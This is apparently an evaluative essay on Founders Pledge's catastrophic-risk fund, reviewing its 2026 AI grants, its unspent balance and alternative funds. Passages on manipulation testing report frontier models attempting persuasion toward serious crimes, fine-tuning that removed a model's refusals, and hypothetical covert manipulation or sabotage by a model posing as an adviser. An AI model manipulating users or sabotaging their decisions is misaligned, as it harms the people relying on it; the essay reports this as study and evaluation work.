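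Google's improvement did not last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) is a retest by the same team. Gemini 3 Pro, at its low reasoning setting, attempted persuasion on about 90 per cent of the crimes, against 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the twelve models in the original study, only two small, old ones had done worse. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were close to zero. These models date from late 2025, and the ranking may have changed since. Martin's article mentions only the improvement, although it came out at least four months after the retest. A donor who read only the article would think that Google had largely fixed the problem.

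The retest also weakens the claim that FAR.AI caused the improvement in 2025. Attempt rates rose and fell from one Gemini release to the next with no overall trend, so some of the 50-point fall may have been part of that variation. However, FAR.AI says Google started work on the problem quickly, and there is no reason to doubt that. Martin left out the better argument for the grant, which is that somebody outside the company has to keep testing if a company can fix a fault in June and ship it again in its next flagship model. FAR.AI also deserves credit for publishing results that undercut its own success story.

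Martin also argues that manipulation is neglected because Google is the only major lab to track it as a formal capability in its published safety framework. Google does track it, as its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro shows, but the claim about the other labs is Martin's own. If he is right, the one company that formally tracks manipulation had the worst score in February, and two companies that don't had nearly perfect scores. Whether a company's framework covers a danger would then be a poor guide to how its models behave, which is a reason to fund tests of the models themselves.

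### Attempts and success

Researchers have a good ethical reason to measure attempts at persuasion, since they can't recruit volunteers to see whether an AI model talks them into terrorism. A model that persuades one person in a thousand could still do great harm if it talks to millions, but a test with a few hundred volunteers would probably record no successes.

But a regulator cannot judge from an attempt rate how much harm to expect. The rate counts weak and strong arguments equally, and Kowal and colleagues found that their AI judge could not reliably grade the strength of an attempt. Google's own tests of Gemini 3 Pro also measured success. The model made more manipulative attempts than its predecessor, but Google found no clear evidence that they worked better. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, and that Google had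 too few data points to show a significant difference. They conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely a better persuader. That is a fair best guess, but the error bars are so wide that the data are also compatible with no change.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) presents a newer method that counts how often a model uses manipulative cues in conversations with real people and measures how their attitudes and behaviour change. It covers several places and several high-stakes subjects, and it also uses Gemini 3 Pro as its test case. This method is closer to what a regulator needs, but studies with human subjects cost far more than simulated conversations and cannot cover the worst topics.

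Martin worries most about a future in which people rely on much more intelligent systems to make their decisions, but the Attempt to Persuade Eval only checks whether a model obeys an explicit instruction to argue for something terrible. Kowal and colleagues concede that a model that quietly builds a user's trust, or sabotages decisions while posing as a helpful adviser, would need a different test. A determined criminal could also get around a model's refusals. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmful examples, its refusal rates on the five kinds of crime dropped from between 9 and 39 per cent to 2 per cent or less.

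The FAR.AI grant has to pay for something beyond the existing test, which the AI Office could run without a donation because it is public and takes about ten minutes on a commercial model. The expensive work is designing tests for covert manipulation and checking them against real people.

### Who should pay for the EU's tests?

The EU AI Office had already funded outside help. The EU AI Act Newsletter describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots, five of them for specific risks, including one worth about €1.2 million for harmful manipulation. Contractors were to hold workshops on how each risk might arise, build evaluation tools, write a standard procedure for assessing the risk, and monitor it afterwards.

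This strengthens the objection to donors adding $700,000, since testing products for a regulator is a public job and the public was paying for it. Governments evidently will pay for this kind of work. FAR.AI itself has an EU contract for a different lot, leading the group that works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One of its partners in that group, SecureBio (2026), had earlier won a US government contract for biological tests.

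Martin's answer is that the nonprofits needed money before the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and that public contracts are often slow to pay. This is plausible, and a few months can matter when the models change so quickly. But if the contract would have covered the same work by the winter, the grants did little more than speed it up. Donors should ask FAR.AI and Apart which tasks their grants paid for that the EU's money did not. The case for the grants would be stronger if they funded research that no contract specifies, such as a test for covert manipulation.

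The AI companies could pay for the tests instead, since they cause the risk and can easily afford it. But a company that hires its own examiner can choose a lenient one or bury the result. FAR.AI would have found it awkward to publish its February post while under contract to Google. A levy on developers, paid to the regulator, would avoid this problem and would be better than relying on charity. Donors could not have created a levy by August, though, so its advantages are a weak argument against these grants.

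Martin goes too far when he calls FAR.AI's work necessary to make the AI Act's standards enforceable by the deadline. The powers took effect on that date regardless of that work, and manipulation is one of five risks in the tender. The tests may also take longer to become useful than the deadline suggests, because regulators need agreed scenarios of manipulation before they can require a company to meet a score. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a task force on the code of practice for general-purpose AI has discussed how to define realistic scenarios, through chatbots, apps or mass-produced content, and expects further work on the methods.

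Martin wrote before August, so his account cannot show whether the AI Office received the tests in time or has used them. A donor should want to know this first, because a deadline was the main justification for both grants. The question should also be easy to answer, unlike the same question about a private dialogue with Chinese experts.

### Making test results comparable

Gemini 3 Pro's score illustrates the problem that the EvalEval grant addresses. The model attempted persuasion on about 90 per cent of the crimes at its low reasoning setting, but only about 25 per cent at its high setting. Someone who saw the 25 per cent figure without knowing the setting would conclude that Gemini had improved since version 2.5.

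Ordinary ability tests have the same problem. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice exam. The scores differed because two sets of testers had used different harnesses, the software that puts the questions to a model and marks its answers. Finding this out took a lengthy investigation, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

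The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, designed a standard format for recording test results. Each record includes who ran the test, whether they work for the developer, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings they used, and how to interpret the score, including whether higher is better. Testers can also attach every question and answer. Software converts results to this format from three common test harnesses, including Inspect AI, made by the UK's AI Security Institute. If two results conflict, the database keeps both so that readers can look for differences in the settings.

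So far, the format has mainly shown how poorly test results are reported. It cannot supply details that were never recorded, and the coalition accepts incomplete records because it would otherwise have very few. About 98 per cent of the results the coalition has collected do not identify the service that ran the model. The format works best for text tests of a single model and only partly covers groups of AI agents.

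The grant pays for Evaluation Cards, a public dashboard built on these records, which is online and has a plain-language view for officials. In *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the coalition invites policymakers to use the site as an evidence base. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used the dashboard to survey about 100,000 published results. They found that 96.5 per cent of the scores lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers reported none of the basic settings and the outsiders reported about 17 per cent. The outsiders' reporting was also poor, but the comparison supports paying for tests that the companies don't run.

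Martin also says that CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, "has adopted the schema". In the coalition's June 2026 paper, Ghosh and colleagues claim only "ongoing engagement" with CAISI and its British counterpart, which could mean anything from regular use to a few meetings. If CAISI had adopted the schema, the coalition would normally say so in its own paper. Until CAISI or the coalition confirms the adoption, donors should not count it as a result. CAISI has worked on the problem, though. It founded an international network of government testing bodies, which has published shared practices for automated tests, as described in NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

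Even without CAISI, this looks like a good use of $63,000. The dashboard is publicly available. IBM Research estimates that rerunning the tests in the database would cost up to $370,000, so the project would pay for itself if it spared other researchers a fifth of that work. The coalition has many other backers and volunteers, so it is unclear how much the grant added.

### Defending the UK's institute

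The most political of the five grants is $100,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that Founders Pledge had recommended in its 2024 guide. It pays for large opinion polls, common messages for groups that favour AI safety, and a newsroom that has placed stories in *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* and on BBC Radio. The aim is to protect the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release.

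Martin justifies the grant by saying that political support for the institute has weakened under the current government. He may well be right, but he does not name a budget cut, a minister or a change of policy. The case for the grant depends on this claim, because the money does most good if the government is wavering and cares what voters think. If the institute is safe, there is little to defend, and if ministers have already decided to shrink it, a few newspaper stories may come too late.

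This is advocacy, and some donors will object to it. Founders Pledge openly includes "politically resilient advocacy that can survive changes in administration" in its AI strategy. The argument for it is that a government can undo in one budget what no charity could afford to rebuild, so even a small chance of preventing this is worth $100,000. Companies that dislike regulation also lobby, and ministers who hear only from them will get a one-sided picture.

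The stronger worry is that advocacy could damage the institute it is meant to protect. The institute is useful partly because companies and politicians of all parties can treat it as a neutral technical body. If it becomes closely associated with a campaign, a future government has one more reason to close it. Polling carries a smaller risk of the same kind, since a group that wants a particular answer can word its questions to get it. The centre could reduce that risk by publishing its full questions and results, including any that show the public doesn't care. The Fund does not offer donors a way to restrict their money to research.

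### Coordinating 130 organisations

Future Matters received nearly a third of the Fund's own money in this round. It runs standing groups through which about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity, in the United States and elsewhere, share information and plan joint responses. Martin illustrates the need for these groups with the release of Claude Mythos, when dozens of organisations separately followed the news, decided whether to react and wrote statements. Some missed their chance to influence the response, and some contradicted each other.

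The Fund has funded something similar before, the Conclave for organisers of unofficial diplomacy, but the price is more reasonable here. This grant costs about $2,300 per organisation. Membership would roughly pay for itself if it saved each organisation a week or two of one researcher's time, which seems achievable in a year with several major model releases.

Contradictory statements sometimes reflect real disagreement rather than poor coordination, though. People who work on AI risk disagree about important things, as the dispute over Founders Pledge's 2024 guide showed, and officials benefit from hearing those disagreements. Martin wants the field to meet the next big release "as one effort rather than as 130 separate ones". That is sensible for sharing facts and dividing up work, but risky for opinions. If 130 organisations give the same message, they can all be wrong, and an official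 who notices that they agreed on it beforehand will treat it as one opinion.

Martin's best evidence of demand is that other organisations handed two international groups over to Future Matters because they saw a need for the groups but could not keep them going. The handovers could also mean that members liked the groups but not enough to pay for them. Future Matters could test this by asking members for a few hundred dollars a year. If most would rather leave than pay, the Fund should reconsider the grant.

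## How to decide whether to give to the Fund

Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, the Fund's appeal to year-end donors, is a poor guide to what a gift would fund. Its list of focus areas, apparently pasted from the Climate Fund's appeal, includes clean energy groups and coal plants in China. Its two examples are Pacific Forum's US–China nuclear talks and the launch of Global Shield, neither of which concerns AI. The pasted list is harmless, but the Pacific Forum example could mislead donors about where their money goes, because it was an advised grant, not one the Fund paid for. The Fund did pay for a later Pacific Forum dialogue, which would have been a fairer example.

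Members give through the Founders Pledge app. Other donors can give through the Founders Pledge website, every.org or Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that encourages people to donate part of their income and advises them on where to give.

The Fund was also a candidate in the 2023 Donation Election, in which users of the Effective Altruism Forum voted on how to divide a pool of donations. The fundraising page that Ruhl set up for the Fund had a target of $50 and closed on Christmas Day without receiving any donations. This is weak evidence about demand, since the Fund received $534,688 that year by other routes.

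### The offer to double donations

In November and December 2026, a banner across the Founders Pledge website invited visitors to double their donation, without details of who was paying, the cap or which gifts qualified. It appeared both on *The Foundry*, a page about the separate fund that pays the organisation's running costs, and above Martin's article on the Fund's AI grants, where a reader could easily take it as an offer to match gifts to the Fund.

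The 2025 offer had clearer terms. According to Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*, the match covered only gifts towards operating expenses, up to $750,000. Donors had used $23,480 of it by 30 October. If the 2026 offer works the same way, it will not double a gift to the Fund, and donors should assume that it won't until Founders Pledge says otherwise.

Even a match that did apply would make a difference only if the matching donor would otherwise have kept the money or given it to something worse. In 2025, Founders Pledge did not name the matching donor or explain what would happen to any unclaimed money. Open Philanthropy backed an earlier campaign to get members to give more, with a $250,000 grant recorded in *Founders Pledge Multiplier Initiative*. A supporter who already covers Founders Pledge's running costs would probably give most of the same money without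 a campaign.

Founders Pledge also told donors in 2025 that each dollar given toward its running costs led to $26 for charity, and that the match would raise this to $52. The $26 is an average, so it doesn't show how much one more dollar would add, and it includes gifts to any charity, some of which members would have made anyway. Founders Pledge counts $1.4 billion as donated so far, of which $355 million, about a quarter, went to opportunities it rates as high-impact.

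### Does the Fund need more money?

At the end of 2025 the Fund had far more money than it had ever spent. Founders Pledge's published figures are as follows:

| Period | Contributed | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $534,688 | $322,170 |
| 2025 | $8,252,884 | $1,676,315 |
| All time to the end of 2025 | $10,926,221 | $3,573,260 |
| All time to the end of 2024 (by subtraction) | $2,673,337 | $1,896,945 |
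| Figures on the 2024 impact page | $5.1 million | $2.1 million |

In 2025 the Fund paid out about 20 per cent of what it took in. On 3 December it held $7,463,410, enough to cover almost four and a half years of grants at the 2025 pace.

The last two rows of the table don't agree. The contributions shown on the 2024 page are $2.4 million too high to fit the later totals, whether the page covers one year or the Fund's whole life. Founders Pledge may have counted a large promise in 2024 that arrived in 2025, or included money that never passed through the Fund. The later totals are probably more accurate, because Founders Pledge reports that giving to its whole catastrophic-risk programme, which includes the Fund, grew by 277 per cent to $10.8 million in 2025. That implies the programme received about $2.9 million in 2024, so the Fund alone can hardly have received $5.1 million.

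The managers made grants faster than the 20 per cent figure suggests. According to the later totals, the Fund started 2025 with less than $800,000 and granted twice that during the year. Founders Pledge refers to "strong funding in late 2025", which probably means that much of the money came too late to spend that year. In the same report, Founders Pledge promised that "the vast majority of the Fund will be deployed in the coming quarters".

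Four quarters have now passed. The grants announced for 2026 are five AI grants from the first half of the year, which cost the Fund just under $1 million, and $100,000 for the Asilomar Dialogues. Together they come to 14 per cent of the December balance. There may well be others, because Founders Pledge has not published a full account of the year and these grants cover little of its work on nuclear and biological risk. But if "the vast majority" means 80 per cent, the Fund would have had to make another $4.9 million in unannounced grants, more than it granted in its first three years. Founders Pledge has probably not kept to its schedule, but it has published no newer balance that would confirm this, so a donor should ask.

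The managers want to be able to act quickly in a crisis, which is a good reason to hold some money back, because a charity that has to raise funds first will act late. But an emergency reserve doesn't need to be as large as $7.46 million, which would pay for eighteen grants the size of the Fund's largest in 2025 ($400,000). Founders Pledge tells donors on every.org that the Fund "is not an investment vehicle". It has gone further for its climate fund by setting out a "spend-down model" in its *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025*, and donors to this Fund could reasonably ask for the same.

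The Fund's balance matters because a new gift changes what the Fund does only once the managers would otherwise have had to turn something down. If the announced grants are the only ones of 2026 and nobody else has given, the Fund has about $6.4 million left. At the 2025 pace, that would last until the autumn of 2030, and a gift made today would pay for extra work only after that. If the managers stepped up to $5 million a year, the gift would pay for extra work from early 2028. Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, a member who gave to the Fund, told Founders Pledge that advanced AI and geopolitical tension make this decade "uniquely decisive". For anyone who gives for that reason, it matters a great deal which of these dates is right.

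This assessment is too strict if a larger balance makes the managers bolder, for instance by letting them promise a grantee three years of support instead of one. Founders Pledge wants more money for its managed funds. A colleague of Hannah Yang, who handles communications for its researchers, wrote in an introduction to her forum post that larger funds would bring "greater flexibility, greater efficiency, and indeed greater impact". Flexibility is a real benefit, but the announced grants of 2026 are no larger than those of 2025.

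The Fund may be limited more by staff than by money. It listed only three staff in September 2026, and finding and checking each grant takes staff time. A donor who wants the Fund to spend more might therefore do more good by paying for staff through the Foundry, where a match is also most likely to apply. The drawback is that the Foundry supports more than 70 people working across every cause that Founders Pledge covers.

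### What independent evaluators have found

No independent evaluator appears to have published an assessment of the Fund. Giving What We Can, which investigates evaluators and grantmakers but doesn't assess charities itself, used to recommend the Fund on the strength of Founders Pledge's reputation. According to its page on the Fund, it withdrew the recommendation because it decided to recommend only programmes backed by evaluators it had investigated and chosen to rely on. The withdrawal therefore doesn't mean that Giving What We Can assessed the Fund and found it lacking.

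Until August 2026 this counted against the Fund, because two rival funds had passed an evaluation: the Long-Term Future Fund, run by EA Funds, and the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Both are now closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) describes an attempt to replace them. Giving What We Can's researchers approached eight candidates, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for an evaluation, with results due by December. They plan more evaluations in early 2027 and name the Founders Pledge Fund as a possible candidate, but only EA Funds has publicly agreed to take part. In the meantime, they list the Founders Pledge Fund among "several promising alternative options" without recommending it.

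A donor in December 2026 therefore has no recently evaluated public fund for AI risk to choose instead, but this doesn't make the Fund itself any better understood. Founders Pledge could easily improve that understanding by agreeing to an evaluation in 2027. The Fund needs one more than most funds do, because it takes no applications and keeps some of its reasoning private.

The departing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that the fund's results mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. A new team using the same name would have inherited a reputation it had not earned, so the managers closed the fund and let their successors start afresh. Founders Pledge kept the name of its Fund while the people running it changed. Most of the diplomacy grants date from Ruhl's time, and the testing grants of 2026 are largely the work of others. Donors should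 give more weight to the newer grants when judging the present team, even though few have had time to produce results.

### The alternatives

| | Founders Pledge's Fund | Transformative AI Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Open | Opened August 2026 | Closing after a last round in late 2026 | Closing after a last round in late 2026 |
| Scope | AI, biological and nuclear risk, great-power conflict | AI, including its overlap with biology and nuclear weapons | Catastrophic risks from new technology | The long-term future |
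| Share for AI | 59% of 2025 grants | All | Apparently all six grants of 2025 | Most, in recent years |
| Applications | Not normally | Always open | Longview chose whom to investigate | Open until it closed |
| Public reporting | Yearly report and a grant list | Quarterly reports promised, the first by the end of 2026 | Yearly report | Grants database |
| Money | $7.46 million in December 2025 | Seed grant of about $1 million | $1.5 million raised in 2025 | Spending what is left |

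The Transformative AI Fund is the natural choice for a donor who cares only about AI and wants to back new projects. EA Funds started it to succeed the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, an average of about $42,000. The new fund expects most grants to be below $150,000. Its managers argue that many institutional funders won't make a first grant of $25,000, and that open applications turn up projects nobody would have thought to ask for. Active grantmaking, by contrast, can create projects like the Conclave that no applicant would have proposed.

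A gift to the Transformative AI Fund would also have more effect on its spending, because $1 million is a small budget and the managers say they could use several times as much. But the fund has almost no track record. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* does not extend the organization's favorable view of the old fund to the new one, because the team is new. It does describe as encouraging the old managers' decision to hand over about $1 million instead of granting it themselves.

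The Emerging Challenges Fund was the closest match to Founders Pledge's Fund. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, its $1.5 million in 2025 came from 2,171 donors, and its six grants included one for discussions of AI and arms control between the United States and China. Now that it has closed, the Founders Pledge Fund seems to be the main public option for small donors who want to support that kind of diplomacy. Donors of more than $100,000 can still use Longview's private funds, including one for frontier AI. Longview sends reports on these funds only to their donors, so the funds suit people who can question the managers directly and don't need outsiders to check the answers.

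Someone who mainly wants an independent opinion can give to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which pools gifts and passes them to the funds it trusts. Giving What We Can will hold most or all of the money given since October until its 2027 evaluations are done. This also delays the money, but by months, with a stated end and a reason donors can check.

A donor can also give directly to a grantee. The Fund publishes the names of its grantees, most of them established organisations, so a donor can use the managers' research for free by picking from the list. That weakens the usual argument against direct giving, made by EA Funds, that professional grantmakers hear of more projects, know the field better and can share the work of checking them across many donors. FAR.AI or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience could spend a gift next month. But a group that has just received $400,000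 may no longer be short of money, so it is worth asking what it would do with more. Direct giving works less well for diplomacy, because a small donor can't easily pay for part of a private meeting, and a large think tank may put an unrestricted gift towards something else entirely.

The Fund suits a donor who wants some of their money to go to great-power diplomacy, doesn't want to choose between AI, nuclear and biological risk, and trusts the managers to decide when to make grants. For a donor who wants to fund only AI work, the other options look better at present, mostly because of the Fund's unspent balance.

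### New money from AI companies

Founders Pledge's case for the Fund depends on other donors neglecting the work it supports. Founders Pledge writes that "far too little philanthropic capital" goes to building international cooperation. That was easy to believe in 2022, but it is harder to believe now that the AI boom has made some of the people most worried about AI extremely rich.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the last private share price before the company went public. After the flotation, *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) put Clark's fortune alone at $23.3 billion. Anthropic also plans a public benefit fund with 5 per cent of its shares, and the OpenAI Foundation holds a stake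 in OpenAI worth about $130 billion (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

Most of that will go to other causes, but if 1 per cent of Berger's figure went to AI safety and governance, that would be $400 million a year, about 240 times what the Fund granted in 2025.

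The money may not arrive on time or in full. The founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable, and Berger's forecast assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Stan adds that independent scrutiny of AI companies would depend on those companies' share prices, which would be a problem if the shares crashed during a safety crisis.

Some work will also stay short of money because the new donors are the wrong people to fund it. Anthropic has ruled out using its benefit fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. If its founders paid for tests of Claude, that would probably raise doubts about the results, and Chinese officials would have reason to distrust a dialogue funded by an American AI company's owners. Michael Dickens, who surveyed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities before Anthropic went public, estimated that work to get safety policies adopted received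 less than a tenth as much money as research, and he called for more advocacy and more drafting of laws. His figure is a quick estimate and he says he has no background in policy, but the imbalance is plausible because many foundations avoid anything political.

Founders Pledge says the Fund fills gaps where the big funders' money is too slow, "too politically constrained, or too closely associated with specific actors". That description fits the Fund's US–China talks and British polling grant well, but it fits the manipulation tests less well because the EU was already paying for some. Founders Pledge also has some ties to the industry. The donors it lists for its running costs include Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

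The new wealth matters most for deciding when to give. On 30 November 2026 Coefficient Giving promised another $3.5 billion to global health programmes that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) explains that it is speeding up its giving because it expects much more money, from itself and others, in the years ahead. A funder who expects that should spend early, while good projects still lack funding and new organisations can grow large enough to use the later money. EA Funds applies the same reasoning to AI, citing the writer Nan Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months matter most.

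On that reasoning, the Fund's reserve is losing value. Money left unspent through 2026 and 2027 misses the period when funding is scarce and then competes with billions in other funding. A donor who finds this persuasive, and still wants to support the Fund's kind of work, should ask Founders Pledge before giving for the Fund's current balance and the amount it expects to grant in 2027. If the Fund does not expect to grant most of its balance that year, a gift made directly to one of its grantees will be used sooner.
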